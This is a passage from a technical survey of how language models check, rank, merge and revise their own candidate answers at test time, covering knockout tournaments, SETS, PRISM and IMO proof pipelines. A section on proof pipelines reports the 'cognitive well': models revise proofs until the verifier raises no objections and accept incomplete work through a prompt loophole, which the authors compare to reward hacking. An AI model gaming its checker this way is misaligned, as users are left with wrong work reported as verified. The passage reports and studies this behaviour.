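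Singh and colleagues also report some failures. On one programming problem, all 16 candidates scored 10 out of 10 when rated separately, and the comparisons ranked the only correct one last. Separate rating picked the correct one, but only because it came first among the tied candidates. On an issue in Django, a Python web framework, a short, correct fix lost to a longer one that changed two files and broke something else. Singh and colleagues suggest that a more complicated fix can look more thorough when the two are side by side.

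### Order bias and the question the judge answers

When language models compare candidates instead of scoring them separately, they tend to favour one because of its position in the prompt, especially when the candidates are similar in quality. Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, address this by asking the model about each pair twice, once in each order. They keep the preference if both answers agree and otherwise choose at random. This doubles the compute needed for comparisons. V1-Infer doesn't swap the order, even though its Swiss phase deliberately pairs near-equal candidates, where order bias should be strongest.

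Guan and Du also split each comparison into five verifier prompts, each covering one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. The candidate that wins on more of the five advances to the next round of a knockout tournament. The table shows the results when the same model wrote and judged eight candidates. The separate checks use the same five aspects, but the model approves or rejects each candidate without comparing it with another. All figures are percentages. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions.

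| Benchmark | Gemini 2.5 Flash: vote | Gemini 2.5 Flash: separate | Gemini 2.5 Flash: pairs | GPT-5-mini: vote | GPT-5-mini: separate | GPT-5-mini: pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (150 problems) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 90.0 | 53.3 | 57.3 | 64.7 |
| HMMT (93) | 37.6 | 32.3 | 38.7 | 25.8 | 29.0 | 35.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (300) | 8.0 | 10.3 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 11.3 |
| Legal chess moves (300) | 62.7 | 62.0 | 73.0 | 43.7 | 49.0 | 53.3 |

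Comparing solutions in pairs beats approving each one separately every time, which supports Singh and colleagues' main claim with different models and a different procedure. The advantage over voting is less consistent, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash on HMMT it is one problem out of 93. Reading two solutions in both orders can also take about four times as many input tokens as separate approval.

When Guan and Du replaced the five aspects with five repeats of a plain question about which solution is better, results fell on every task. In six of ten combinations of model and task, they fell below the majority vote. With candidates from GPT-5.2 on the AIME, the majority vote scored 66.0%, plain comparisons 69.3% and comparisons by aspect 82.7%. This test used smaller models to judge a larger model's candidates, so it may understate what plain self-comparison can do. Still, the advantage of comparing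 pairs evidently depends on the judging criteria in the prompt.

### Knockout tournaments and when they must succeed

A knockout tournament needs only N − 1 matches for N candidates, but a correct candidate is eliminated if it loses once. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a tournament is certain to succeed in the long run on a given problem under two assumptions. The first is that each candidate is correct with some probability p above zero. The second is that, for every pair of a correct and a wrong candidate, the model picks the correct one with a probability q above one half.

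The winner of a first-round match is correct if both candidates were correct, or if exactly one was and the model chose it. The chance of this is

p² + 2p(1 − p)q = p + (2q − 1)p(1 − p)

This is greater than p whenever q is above one half, so the share of correct candidates grows with each round. Applying the same formula to the new share gives the share after the next round. Chen and colleagues prove that the chance of a correct final winner approaches 1 as the number of candidates grows. Repeating each comparison and taking the majority result raises q, which makes the chance approach 1 faster.

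Suppose that 10% of candidates are correct and that the model picks the right one in 70% of comparisons. The formula gives these chances of a correct winner:

| Candidates | One comparison per match | Four comparisons per match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 24% | 32% |
| 64 | 50% | 72% |
| 1,024 | 85% | 98% |

Unlike voting, this works even if one wrong answer is far more common than the correct one. But if q is below one half, more rounds and more repeats both reduce accuracy. Both cases occur on Zhao and colleagues' test set of difficult solution pairs, which were left over from Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 43.2% with a single comparison to 35.4% with a vote among five, while o1-preview's rose from 84.5% to 92%.

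The assumptions apply to each problem separately, so a benchmark score can still level off if some problems don't meet them. Chen and colleagues tested the knockout on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. With a mixture of two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, accuracy rose from 45% to 55% at 64 candidates. On the questions where q was estimated from an earlier run to be above one half, accuracy rose from 55% to 80% in new trials, then leveled off. The estimate was rough, so some of those questions probably didn't meet the condition.

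The knockout can also beat voting with fewer model calls. With QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, a knockout with four candidates and two comparisons per match beat a vote among 16, using at most 12 calls instead of 16. With Llama 3.1 by itself, the knockout did not consistently beat the vote. All the models improved with more candidates on engineering questions, where there is reasoning to compare, but not on philosophy questions. Chen and colleagues suspect that comparing candidates helps little when the model lacks the relevant knowledge.

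A league is less fragile than a knockout. Each candidate meets several opponents, and the one with the highest average win rate wins, much as in V1-Infer. In the long run, the league picks a correct candidate if some correct candidates have a higher average win rate than every wrong one. A correct candidate can therefore consistently lose to one wrong candidate and still finish first. The guarantee would fail if a wrong candidate beat nearly all its opponents.

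In practice, the two formats scored about the same. With 16 candidates, comparing each with four or five opponents worked nearly as well as comparing it with all 15, which is consistent with V1-Infer's results using an average of six opponents. *Mid-Harness* (2026) uses margin-weighted win rates to choose the next action for an agent working in a computer terminal. With four possible actions, it compares all six pairs. For larger pools, it first compares each candidate with its neighbors in a ring, then compares the rest with the best few.

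Guan and Du found that redrawing the knockout bracket changed their results little, because most problems had several correct candidates. If only one candidate were correct, the knockout would be more likely to end with a wrong solution. Their five-aspect vote chose the correct solution in 78% to 92% of matches between a correct and a wrong one, depending on the task and model. If those rates held in every round, a lone correct candidate among eight would win all three of its matches between 48% and 79% of the time.

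### Showing the model every candidate at once

The system can also put all the candidates into one prompt, which is known as listwise selection. This takes less compute than comparing pairs, since one prompt with 16 candidates contains 16 solutions, whereas 48 pairwise comparisons contain 96. Universal self-consistency, a listwise method from 2023, prompts the model to name the candidate most consistent with the others. It was designed for answers that a program can't count, such as explanations. Because it selects for agreement rather than correctness, even a model that judged consistency perfectly would usually pass over a correct answer that appears only once.

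Ahmed and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, tested this method on models with two to three billion parameters. With Qwen2.5-3B, it didn't improve accuracy on 50 MATH problems for any number of candidates tested, and with 16 candidates it was 12 points less accurate than submitting the first one. Choosing the most common answer from the same models helped considerably. They shortened the candidates to fit them in the prompt, but including them in full made no difference. Such small models probably can't judge 16 solutions at once, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

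Some newer methods still select an answer by agreement but don't ask the model to choose. Ahmed and Elafifi convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, group similar vectors, and return the most central answer in the largest group. ModeX, another 2026 method, groups answers by the phrases they share. Neither is self-verification, since no model judges the answers, and both favour the common answer over a rare correct one.

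### Merging candidates into a new answer

Selection cannot beat coverage, because it only returns candidates that already exist. Merging could, in principle, combine a good start from one candidate with a good ending from another. The best-known merging method is recursive self-aggregation (RSA), from *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025). In the set-up that Singh and colleagues tested, the model starts with 16 candidates, reads them in 16 groups of four, and writes one improved solution per group. These solutions form the next pool of 16, and the process repeats for ten rounds.

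Merging candidates over several rounds often improves the average candidate, but Singh and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct candidate, fell with every round on LiveCodeBench for both GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Accuracy after merging rarely exceeded the coverage of the original 16 candidates, which is the accuracy a perfect judge would reach by choosing among them.

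A rare correct solution can be lost by chance. Suppose that one candidate in a pool of 16 is correct, and that the model builds the next pool by merging 16 random groups of four. Each group has a one in four chance of including the correct solution. If a merge then keeps it a quarter of the time, the same rate as picking one of the four at random, the next pool contains one correct solution on average. But there is a 36% chance that it contains none, and later merges would then have to rediscover the answer. The chance of losing the correct solution is higher if the model tends to favor the three wrong solutions in a group.

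On LiveCodeBench, V1-Infer reached 76% with 48 comparisons, higher than RSA's best result with many more calls. Singh and colleagues, who developed V1-Infer, ran RSA with fixed population and group sizes, and it might do better with other settings.

The two approaches also work together. Singh and colleagues ran RSA on AIME 2025 and compared the 16 candidates in pairs after every second round. They kept the best eight and formed the next 16 groups from those. Accuracy reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, in less time than RSA alone needed for a similar result. Those two figures differ by one problem out of 30, so the time saved is the more interesting finding. When they chose the eight by rating each candidate separately, RSA improved more slowly than it did with no ratings.

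### Tasks with no answer to count

Unlike majority voting, comparison doesn't require candidates to have matching answers, so it should suit tasks such as writing essays, giving advice and fixing software. Results on SWE-bench Lite support this for software, though each fix is still either right or wrong. There is much less evidence about tasks where quality is a matter of degree.

One obstacle is that the candidates may be too similar. Ahmed and Elafifi collected 64 answers to each of 120 open-ended prompts from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. All 64 answers to "Should I buy a horse?" opened the same way and differed only in the factors they listed. In a sample of eight answers per prompt, the largest group of similar answers typically contained 97% of them. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, the figure was 38%. Across three model families, choosing answers by agreement improved quality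 by at most 0.30 points on a ten-point scale, as rated by a separate model.

Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 did not solve this. Answers became more varied, but their quality fell by 0.81 points, and choosing among them recovered only 0.17. These results may not carry over to pairwise checking, because the grouping depends on overall meaning, so two answers with the same outline count as similar even if one is much better argued. A direct comparison might still show which is better, but Ahmed and Elafifi did not test one.

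Guan and Du come closer with a chess task. The model suggests White's next move in a position from a grandmaster game, and a chess engine measures the quality of the move in pawns, so there are better and worse answers but no single right one. When the models judged their own suggestions, choosing a move by comparison beat taking the most common one by 0.05 pawns for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.08 for GPT-5-mini. The gain was much larger, 0.64 pawns, when GPT-5-mini judged moves from the weaker Qwen3-8B, but that isn't self-verification. Chess moves are also easy to count and score, unlike summaries or long-form writing, which Guan and Du did not test.

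On such tasks, people may also disagree about what makes an answer better. Guan and Du let the user add a criterion to the five aspects and give it extra votes. Giving attacking play triple weight made the system choose checks and captures 36% to 42% more often, and giving brevity triple weight made the chosen AIME solutions 13% to 16% shorter. Across the mathematics benchmarks, preferring shorter solutions reduced the number of correct answers by at most three in any setting.

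## Using the model's own verdicts to steer a search

A model's verdicts on finished answers only affect which one the system submits. A system can also use verdicts earlier, to choose which partial solutions to continue or whether to make another attempt. This saves compute if the model stops working on solutions that have already gone wrong. But a solution dropped halfway never becomes a candidate, so mistaken verdicts are more serious here because they can reduce coverage as well as harm selection.

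### Keeping the best partial solutions

The basic procedure is a beam search guided by the model's own ratings:

1. The model writes several possible first steps.
2. The model rates each partial solution, for example by judging whether the reasoning so far is sound.
3. The system keeps the few with the best ratings and discards the rest.
4. The model writes several continuations of each survivor, and the system repeats the rating and discarding until the solutions are finished.

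Suppose the task is to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic. If the first operation leaves 1, 1 and 2, no combination of them reaches 24, and a model that detects this can abandon the attempt before the last two operations.

Two methods from 2023 established the use of a model's own verdicts to steer a search. Tree of Thoughts arranges reasoning steps in a tree and prompts the model to evaluate them. Self-evaluation guided beam search combines the model's rating of each step with the probability the model assigned to that step when generating it.

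Some later work keeps the tree search but no longer relies on the model to judge its own steps. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Step-level Verifier-guided Hybrid Test-Time Scaling for Large Language Models* that hallucination makes such self-feedback unreliable. They instead use a process reward model, a learned verifier that scores each step from 0 to 1. Their system pauses the generator at every blank line, where ordinary chat models tend to separate their steps. If a step scores below a threshold, the generator criticises and rewrites it, and the system keeps the new version only if it scores higher.

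With four generators, revising single steps in this way worked better than revising whole solutions with the same verifier. This is evidence for checking individual steps when the verifier's scores are reliable, but the generators weren't judging their own work. Chang and colleagues also left out models trained to reason at length, because those models' reasoning doesn't divide into clear steps. This limits how far the result applies to current models, most of which reason at length.

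### How often to check

A system can check its output after every token, after every step, or only at the end, as best-of-N does.

Frequent checks use a lot of compute because each one has to read everything written so far. For a 2,000-token solution in 20 equal steps, a single check at the end reads 2,000 tokens, while checking after every step reads 100 tokens, then 200, and so on, for a total of 21,000. Checking after every token would read about two million. Caching the computation for earlier text avoids some of this work, but the model still has to generate a new verdict each time. If each verdict took 13,000 tokens of reasoning, as in the Gemini 1.5 Pro procedure, 20 verdicts would take 260,000 tokens.

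Systems that evaluate very short pieces of text need a signal that takes less compute than a written verdict. Chang and colleagues describe a 2024 tree search that divides the text into pieces of 32 or 64 tokens and scores each piece using the log probabilities of alternative tokens. However, token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness.

The amount of compute saved depends on how early the model can detect mistakes. If it drops a 20-step solution after an error at step 3, it avoids generating 85% of the steps. But early steps are often hard to judge, because a solution that starts sensibly can still reach a wrong answer, and an odd first step can turn out to be the key idea.

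### What an early mistake costs

A made-up example shows how frequent checks can help or hurt. A problem takes four steps. If a solution is correct so far, the model gets the next step right 60% of the time, and a solution that goes wrong stays wrong. Without any checks, about 13% of solutions (0.6⁴) end up correct.

Now suppose the model checks every partial solution after each step. It accepts 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the incorrect ones, and the system replaces the rejected ones with copies of the accepted ones. If 60% of the pool is correct after the first step, the model accepts correct solutions making up 54% of the pool and incorrect ones making up 12%, so the correct share rises to 54/66 = 82%.

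What happens next depends on whether later checks catch errors that earlier ones missed. The table gives the share of correct solutions after each step and check.

| Step | No checks | Each check is a new chance to catch an old error | An error missed once is always missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 36% | 74% | 61% |
| 3 | 22% | 71% | 42% |
| 4 | 13% | 69% | 26% |

A single check on the finished solutions, with the same acceptance rates, would give 31%. Checking at every step more than doubles that figure in one case and lowers it in the other, where a correct solution has to pass four checks but a wrong one has to be wrongly accepted only once. Real models probably fall between these two cases.

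These figures apply to a large pool. If only one branch is correct all the way through, it has a 0.9⁴ = 66% chance of passing all four checks, or 12% over 20 steps.

A wrong verdict also does more harm early in the search. Suppose the system would have grown 64 full solutions from one correct first step, about 14 of them correct (0.6³ ≈ 22%). Falsely rejecting that first step removes all 14, while falsely rejecting a finished solution removes only that one. If the system instead accepts an incorrect first step, it may use its remaining compute on 64 solutions that all inherit the error.

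### Prism: pruning drafts in a diffusion model

Most language models generate text from left to right, so an early check can cover only the beginning of an answer. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many passes, called denoising steps. At any point, it can predict all the missing tokens at once, which gives the checker a rough draft of the whole answer.

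Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, use these drafts to prune a search. The model reads the problem and its own draft, and the prompt asks whether the draft is likely to be correct, with only "Yes" or "No" allowed. The system takes the model's raw scores for the two words, s(Yes) and s(No), and turns them into a probability:

score = exp(s(Yes)) / [exp(s(Yes)) + exp(s(No))]

This normalization ignores every word except "Yes" and "No". For example, raw scores of 2 for "Yes" and 1 for "No" give 0.73. The method produces a graded score from a single check, unlike sampling a yes or no.

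The search has three stages:

1. The model develops 16 drafts without any pruning, since very early drafts are too unstable to judge.
2. Every few denoising steps, the model scores the drafts and the system keeps the best ones, four in the main setting. It makes variations of each by masking some of the tokens the model was least sure of, and the pool gradually shrinks to eight.
3. The model finishes those eight, and the system takes a majority vote.

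Bai and colleagues count denoising calls and checking calls separately. On GSM8K, one attempt by LLaDA-8B-Instruct took 256 denoising calls and was right 67.6% of the time. A vote among 16 attempts reached 87.5% with 4,096 denoising calls, while Prism reached 85.3% with 1,048. Prism also made about 30 checking calls per question, but each produces only a single token, so leaving them out makes little difference here. In the setting that used the least compute, though, Prism made 27 checking calls and 283 denoising calls, or nearly one check for every ten denoising calls.

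The verdicts account for a fairly small part of the improvement. When the system pruned at random instead, accuracy was 81.6%, which preserved 14 of the 17.7 points gained over a single attempt. An ordinary vote among eight complete attempts reached 82.7% but used twice as much compute as Prism. The self-checks seem to add about four points and some confidence in stopping half the drafts early.

Pruning too hard can reduce accuracy, as it did on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Keeping four drafts at each pruning round solved 79.3% of the problems, while keeping only one solved 68.3%, or 18 fewer problems. Starting to prune after 10% of the denoising steps instead of 40% lowered the result to 72.6%. Pruning at every step in the window rather than every third step solved four fewer problems, a difference that could easily be chance. Bai and colleagues compared these settings on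 the test problems themselves, so the best setting's score is probably slightly inflated.

Prism also tests its scores directly by having a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, decide which drafts to keep. Prism's choices agreed with the larger model's moderately well, with F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement). But the larger model was also judging unfinished drafts, so this measures only agreement between two models, and some of the drafts they both rejected may have led to correct answers.

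### Revising until the model accepts

In a revision loop, the model finishes an answer before checking it, and a rejection leads to another attempt. SETS, short for Self-Enhanced Test-Time Scaling, runs many such loops in parallel. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *SETS*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. The model samples m answers independently.
2. For each answer, the model lists the conditions in the problem, checks them one by one, and ends with a verdict.
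3. If the verdict is "correct", that answer is final. Otherwise the model writes a new one after reading its earlier answers and their checks.
4. This continues for up to n rounds, and the last answer stands even if the model still rejects it.
5. The system takes a majority vote among the m final answers.

The verdicts only determine which answers the model rewrites, and the vote then selects the final answer. The system counts a verdict as a rejection if it contains a phrase such as "solution is incorrect", and as an acceptance otherwise.

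In one example, the task was to find the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro first answered 202020. While checking whether a smaller number would work, it found the correct answer, 2220, and replaced its first answer with it.

The table compares SETS with simpler methods, all using Gemini 1.5 Pro. SETS used 20 answers and up to three rounds. "Filtered vote" means voting only among the answers the model accepted, without revising any. "One loop" means revising a single answer for up to five rounds. Accuracy is in percent, with the average number of output tokens per question in brackets.

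| Benchmark | Vote among 100 | Filtered vote among 50 | One loop | SETS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planning | 49.9 (35,000) | 60.6 (45,000) | 59.5 (4,000) | 68.5 (48,000) |
| Meeting planning | 48.8 (56,000) | 55.7 (73,000) | 54.1 (5,000) | 59.6 (63,000) |
| MATH | 87.8 (47,000) | 88.7 (47,000) | 87.8 (1,400) | 89.3 (25,000) |
| AIME 2024–2025 | 32.2 (83,000) | 28.3 (84,000) | 23.3 (5,000) | 33.3 (81,000) |
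| LiveBench Reasoning | 52.2 (46,000) | 58.7 (50,000) | 48.0 (1,500) | 60.7 (30,000) |
| Predicting program output | 54.3 (17,000) | 64.9 (30,000) | 74.9 (1,100) | 77.8 (21,000) |

SETS helps most on planning, where the model can check a plan against a list of explicit conditions, and on predicting program output. On the AIME, its lead over voting is less than one question out of 60. A single loop gets within three points of SETS on program output while using about a twentieth of the tokens.

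These results use fixed settings. For their main graphs, Chen, Ren and colleagues use the test questions to choose the best setting for each budget. This favours SETS because it has two numbers to tune, while voting has only one.

Revision can also lower accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash initially got 94.8% of the MATH problems right. One round of checking and revising lowered this by 3.8 points, and after two rounds it was still 1.8 points below the initial score. Only 15% of the answers the model flagged as wrong were actually wrong. When nearly every answer is right, even a modest rate of false rejection means most revisions start from a correct answer. The same procedure raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy on program output by 22 points, from a starting point of 53%. In that case, 89% of the flagged answers were wrong.

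Two trip-planning cases show how the checks fail. In one, the model marked every condition of a correct plan as satisfied, but then rejected the plan after concluding, in a sentence that contradicted itself, that the stay in Amsterdam was the wrong length. In the other, the model accepted a plan that included a flight from Santorini to Stockholm, marking the flight as correct although the problem listed only the flight in the opposite direction. In SETS, the first mistake causes a correct plan to be rewritten, and the second stops revision before the error is fixed.

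SETS still helps some models that reason at length before answering. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in its thinking mode and a budget of a million output tokens per question, SETS beat voting on all six benchmarks. The lead was 10.4 points on meeting planning, 3.3 on the AIME and about one on trip planning. But SETS with thinking turned off did worse than voting with thinking turned on, so the extra checks didn't make up for weaker reasoning.

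### Whole proofs

A proof has no short final answer to count, so a vote can't rescue a loop that accepts bad work. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop of this kind for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students that requires full proofs. The same model does all the work:

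1. The model writes a proof, with instructions to report partial results honestly if it can't finish.
2. It reviews and improves the proof. This gives it a second allowance of reasoning, since Gemini 2.5 Pro's limit of 32,768 thinking tokens usually ran out on the first attempt.
3. In the role of verifier, the model writes a bug report that separates critical errors from gaps in justification. It must not repair anything.
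4. The model can review the report and delete complaints that it finds mistaken.
5. It revises the proof using the report, and the checking starts again.

The system accepts a proof only if it passes five checks, and gives up if serious problems persist. It may run the whole procedure many times on one problem.

Huang and Yang report that Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from 2025 this way. (They give this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%.) They published the proofs in full but name no outside grader for them. For comparison, they cite a score of 31.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone from MathArena, an independent evaluation project. MathArena had the model pick the best of 32 attempts, which people then graded. The two figures come from different graders as well as different methods.

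The 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students was a better test. MathArena ran the published code itself with Gemini 2.5 Pro and graded the solutions at 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone.

The same pipeline did far worse on the advanced part of IMO-ProofBench, a set of 30 olympiad-style problems. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which the pipeline's own verifier gave five perfect marks each to solutions for 28 of the 30 problems. A grader with a human reference solution found most of those solutions completely wrong, and the expert-graded score was 24%. Passing five checks appears to be much weaker evidence of correctness on harder problems.

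Dang and colleagues call this failure a cognitive well. The model revises the proof in response to the verifier's objections until none remain, but the proof is still wrong. They suggest that this resembles reward hacking, in which a system learns to satisfy the measure of success instead of doing the task. In one case they studied, the verifier accepted a "solution" that was explicitly labeled incomplete and claimed only two partial results. They attribute this to a loophole in the checking prompt. Presumably a partial proof can pass because the verifier is prompted to check whether each step is justified, and every step in a partial proof may be.

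Their own pipeline keeps the loop but tests doubtful claims outside it. It works on about four proofs at a time and accepts one after three perfect grades. If the proofs get stuck, the model picks out the unproved claims they depend on. It then tries both to prove and to disprove each one, in new conversations that don't include the original proof. A disproof gives the model a reason to abandon the whole approach, which a list of small complaints may not.

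This step made a large difference with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 30 problems. The full pipeline scored 55%, but only 34.3% without this step, even with up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many as the full pipeline used on the hardest problem. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the full pipeline scored 87.6% at about $9 per problem. Most of these scores come from an automatic grader with reference solutions. Human experts graded one full run each with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and their scores were close to the automatic ones. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which relies on a model trained to check proofs, scored 61.9% at an estimated cost of up to $3,000 per problem.

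Dang and colleagues also found that a more accurate grader made their pipeline worse. When they showed the grader three other attempts at the same problem, its marks matched human marks more often, 49.8% of the time instead of 28.1%, but it also accepted more flawed proofs, 26.9% instead of 17.2%. False acceptances do more harm in a revision loop because they end the search, whereas a falsely rejected proof just gets another round of work. Pruning in a tree search can't undo a false rejection, so a strict checker suits a revision loop better.

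### Research systems and commercial products

Google DeepMind's Aletheia, which runs on a version of Google's extended reasoning system, Gemini Deep Think, applies the same kind of loop to research mathematics. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Aletheia as a generator, a verifier and a reviser working in turn. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it also searches the web to confirm theorems and uses external tools to check complicated expressions, so its results don't show what self-verification can do alone.

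The best-documented test of this loop is First Proof, a set of ten lemmas that eleven mathematicians released from their current research. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that a majority of human assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of them, while expert review found an internal OpenAI model correct on about five. Aletheia also solved four open problems without human help in a study of 700 posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. These counts show that the loop can produce proofs that experts accept, but not how many wrong proofs its verifier let through, which a user without an expert at hand would need to know.

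In August 2026, OpenAI released solutions by its model Astra to ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. All of them have certificates in Lean, an executable verifier, so readers can check them without trusting the model's judgement.

Much less is public about the reasoning products that laboratories sell. Dang and colleagues describe the 2025 gold-medal systems as customized pipelines with models trained for "parallel thinking". They report scores of 39% and 65% on the 30 advanced problems for two versions of Deep Think, but Google has not disclosed how much compute either used. In 2025, Huang and Yang could not test Deep Think, Grok-4 Heavy or GPT-5 Pro in their pipeline, because none was available through a programming interface and users couldn't turn off web search. Outsiders can't tell from a score whether a product takes a vote among its attempts, merges them,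 or ranks them with the same model or a separate one, so the success of these products is weak evidence for self-verification in particular.

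## Testing how well a model judges its own answers

Anyone planning to use self-verification can first test how accurately the model grades its own answers to problems with known solutions. This test takes a small fraction of the compute of a full search, and it can show whether the model marks its wrong answers as correct nearly as often as its right ones.

### Running a labelled pilot

The test is a small trial run, or pilot:

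1. Collect problems like the ones the system will face, with known answers.
2. Have the model write several candidates for each problem. Iyengar typically uses 8 to 64.
3. Mark each candidate right or wrong against the known answer.
4. Have the model check every candidate without the known answer, using the same prompt and number of verdicts as the real system.
5. Calculate the true acceptance rate, τ, and the false acceptance rate, f.

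A checker can have high accuracy and still be useless. Suppose 90% of a model's candidate answers are correct. A checker that accepts all of them is right 90% of the time but can't help the system choose. A checker that accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones is right only 80% of the time, but 97% of the answers it accepts are correct.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, propose a measure that reflects this difference. If p is the share of candidates that are correct, then

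precision = pτ / [pτ + (1 − p)f]

verifier gain = precision − p

Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The checker that accepts everything has a gain of zero, and the other has a gain of seven points. Lu and colleagues tested the measure with 12 open models, pairing every generator with every checker. The generator wrote up to ten answers, stopping when the checker accepted one. The gain predicted from a single round of checks tracked the actual improvement, more closely with ten attempts than with three.

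The pilot needs many different problems because candidates for the same problem often repeat the same mistake. If 200 wrong candidates come from only five problems, they may be little more informative than five separate tests of the checker.

The results also go out of date when the generator changes. Iyengar used 19 reward models with fixed pass marks to compare wrong MATH answers from two sizes of Llama 3.1. The larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the reward models. In self-verification, a new model replaces both the generator and the checker, so rates measured on the old model may not apply.

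### Why easy problems flatter a checker

Many checkers score candidates instead of accepting or rejecting them. A common measure of such a checker is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is perfect.

AUROC can be misleading if it pools candidates from different problems. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, illustrate this with a checker that recognises which problem is easy and nothing else:

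| Problem | Correct candidates | Wrong candidates | Score of every candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Over all 20 candidates, the AUROC is 0.9. If a score of 1 means acceptance, the checker accepts 90% of the correct candidates and 10% of the wrong ones. But within each problem every candidate has the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5 and choosing the top scorer means picking at random. The system's accuracy is 90% on the easy problem and 10% on the hard one, which averages to 50%, the same as with a single attempt.

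Verifier gain has the same weakness. Here the pooled precision is 90% and the model's accuracy is 50%, so the formula predicts a 40-point gain that the system would never get. The close match in Lu and colleagues' experiments suggests that real checkers are rarely this extreme, but a correlation doesn't rule out that the formula somewhat overstates the gain.

The remedy is to calculate AUROC separately for each problem and average the results. This average leaves out problems where the candidates are all right or all wrong, because selecting among them can't change the result.

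A well-calibrated score can fail in the same way. A score is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it rates at 0.7 are correct. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that a score can be perfectly calibrated and still not distinguish between answers to the same question, as would happen if every answer received the model's average success rate on that question.

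Real scores show some of this effect. Zhou and colleagues tested five reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science, using scores based on token probabilities. The scores were better at identifying questions the model tended to get right than at identifying the right answers to a given question. For GPT-OSS-20B, they were nearly useless for the latter. Iyengar found a smaller difference for a language model that rates software fixes, with an AUROC of 0.79 when pooled across issues and 0.75 within each issue. Neither result comes from a model's written verdicts on its own work, so the size of the effect for such verdicts is uncertain.

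The timing of the judgment also matters. Zhou and colleagues found that information about a question's difficulty appears early in a response, while the weaker information about whether the answer is right is concentrated near the end. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports something similar for stated confidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence ratings in mathematics had an AUROC of 0.50 when given before answering and 0.79 when given afterwards.

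### A benchmark of hard cases

Zhao and colleagues collected difficult solution pairs from Gemini 1.5 Pro's failures, and these pairs form a benchmark with two tasks. Each pair has a correct and a wrong solution. In the scoring task, a model sees one solution and decides whether it is correct. In the comparison task, it sees both and picks the correct one.

One entry is a liar-and-truth-teller puzzle, which states that Quan tells the truth. Farid calls Quan a liar, so Farid lies. Luna calls Farid a liar, so Luna tells the truth. Anika says Luna tells the truth, so Anika does too. The wrong solution claims that Luna also called Quan a liar, which would make Luna a liar, but the puzzle contains no such statement. To catch the error, a checker has to search about 30 sentences and confirm that the statement is missing.

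A separate set contains solutions that reach the right answer by coincidence, despite a fatal error. A checker should reject these.

The table shows the results for single verdicts, converted to acceptance rates. A good checker has high figures in the first and last columns and low figures in the other two.

| Model | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Coincidentally right solutions accepted | Correct choice between two |
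|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 69.0% | 77.8% | 43.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.6% | 77.5% | 66.7% | 56.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73.5% | 55.5% | 40.0% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 75.4% | 43.5% | 46.7% | 80.0% |
| o1-preview | 100% | 31.2% | 20.0% | 84.5% |

GPT-4o accepted wrong solutions almost as often as correct ones. The two models trained to reason at length, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, did much better at comparison, and o1-preview was also far better at scoring. All five models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems.

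The benchmark is also deliberately difficult and quite small. Judging by the reported percentages, it contains only about nine solutions that are right by coincidence. The prompts did little more than describe the task, unlike the detailed ones in the main experiments. The benchmark doesn't measure self-verification, because Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the solutions and Zhao and colleagues didn't test that model. A team could build a self-verification version by keeping the problems from its own pilot on which its model most often chose wrongly.

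### Early pessimism and results by task

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues concluded that models cannot yet correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Stechly and colleagues reported negative results on planning and puzzles in 2024.

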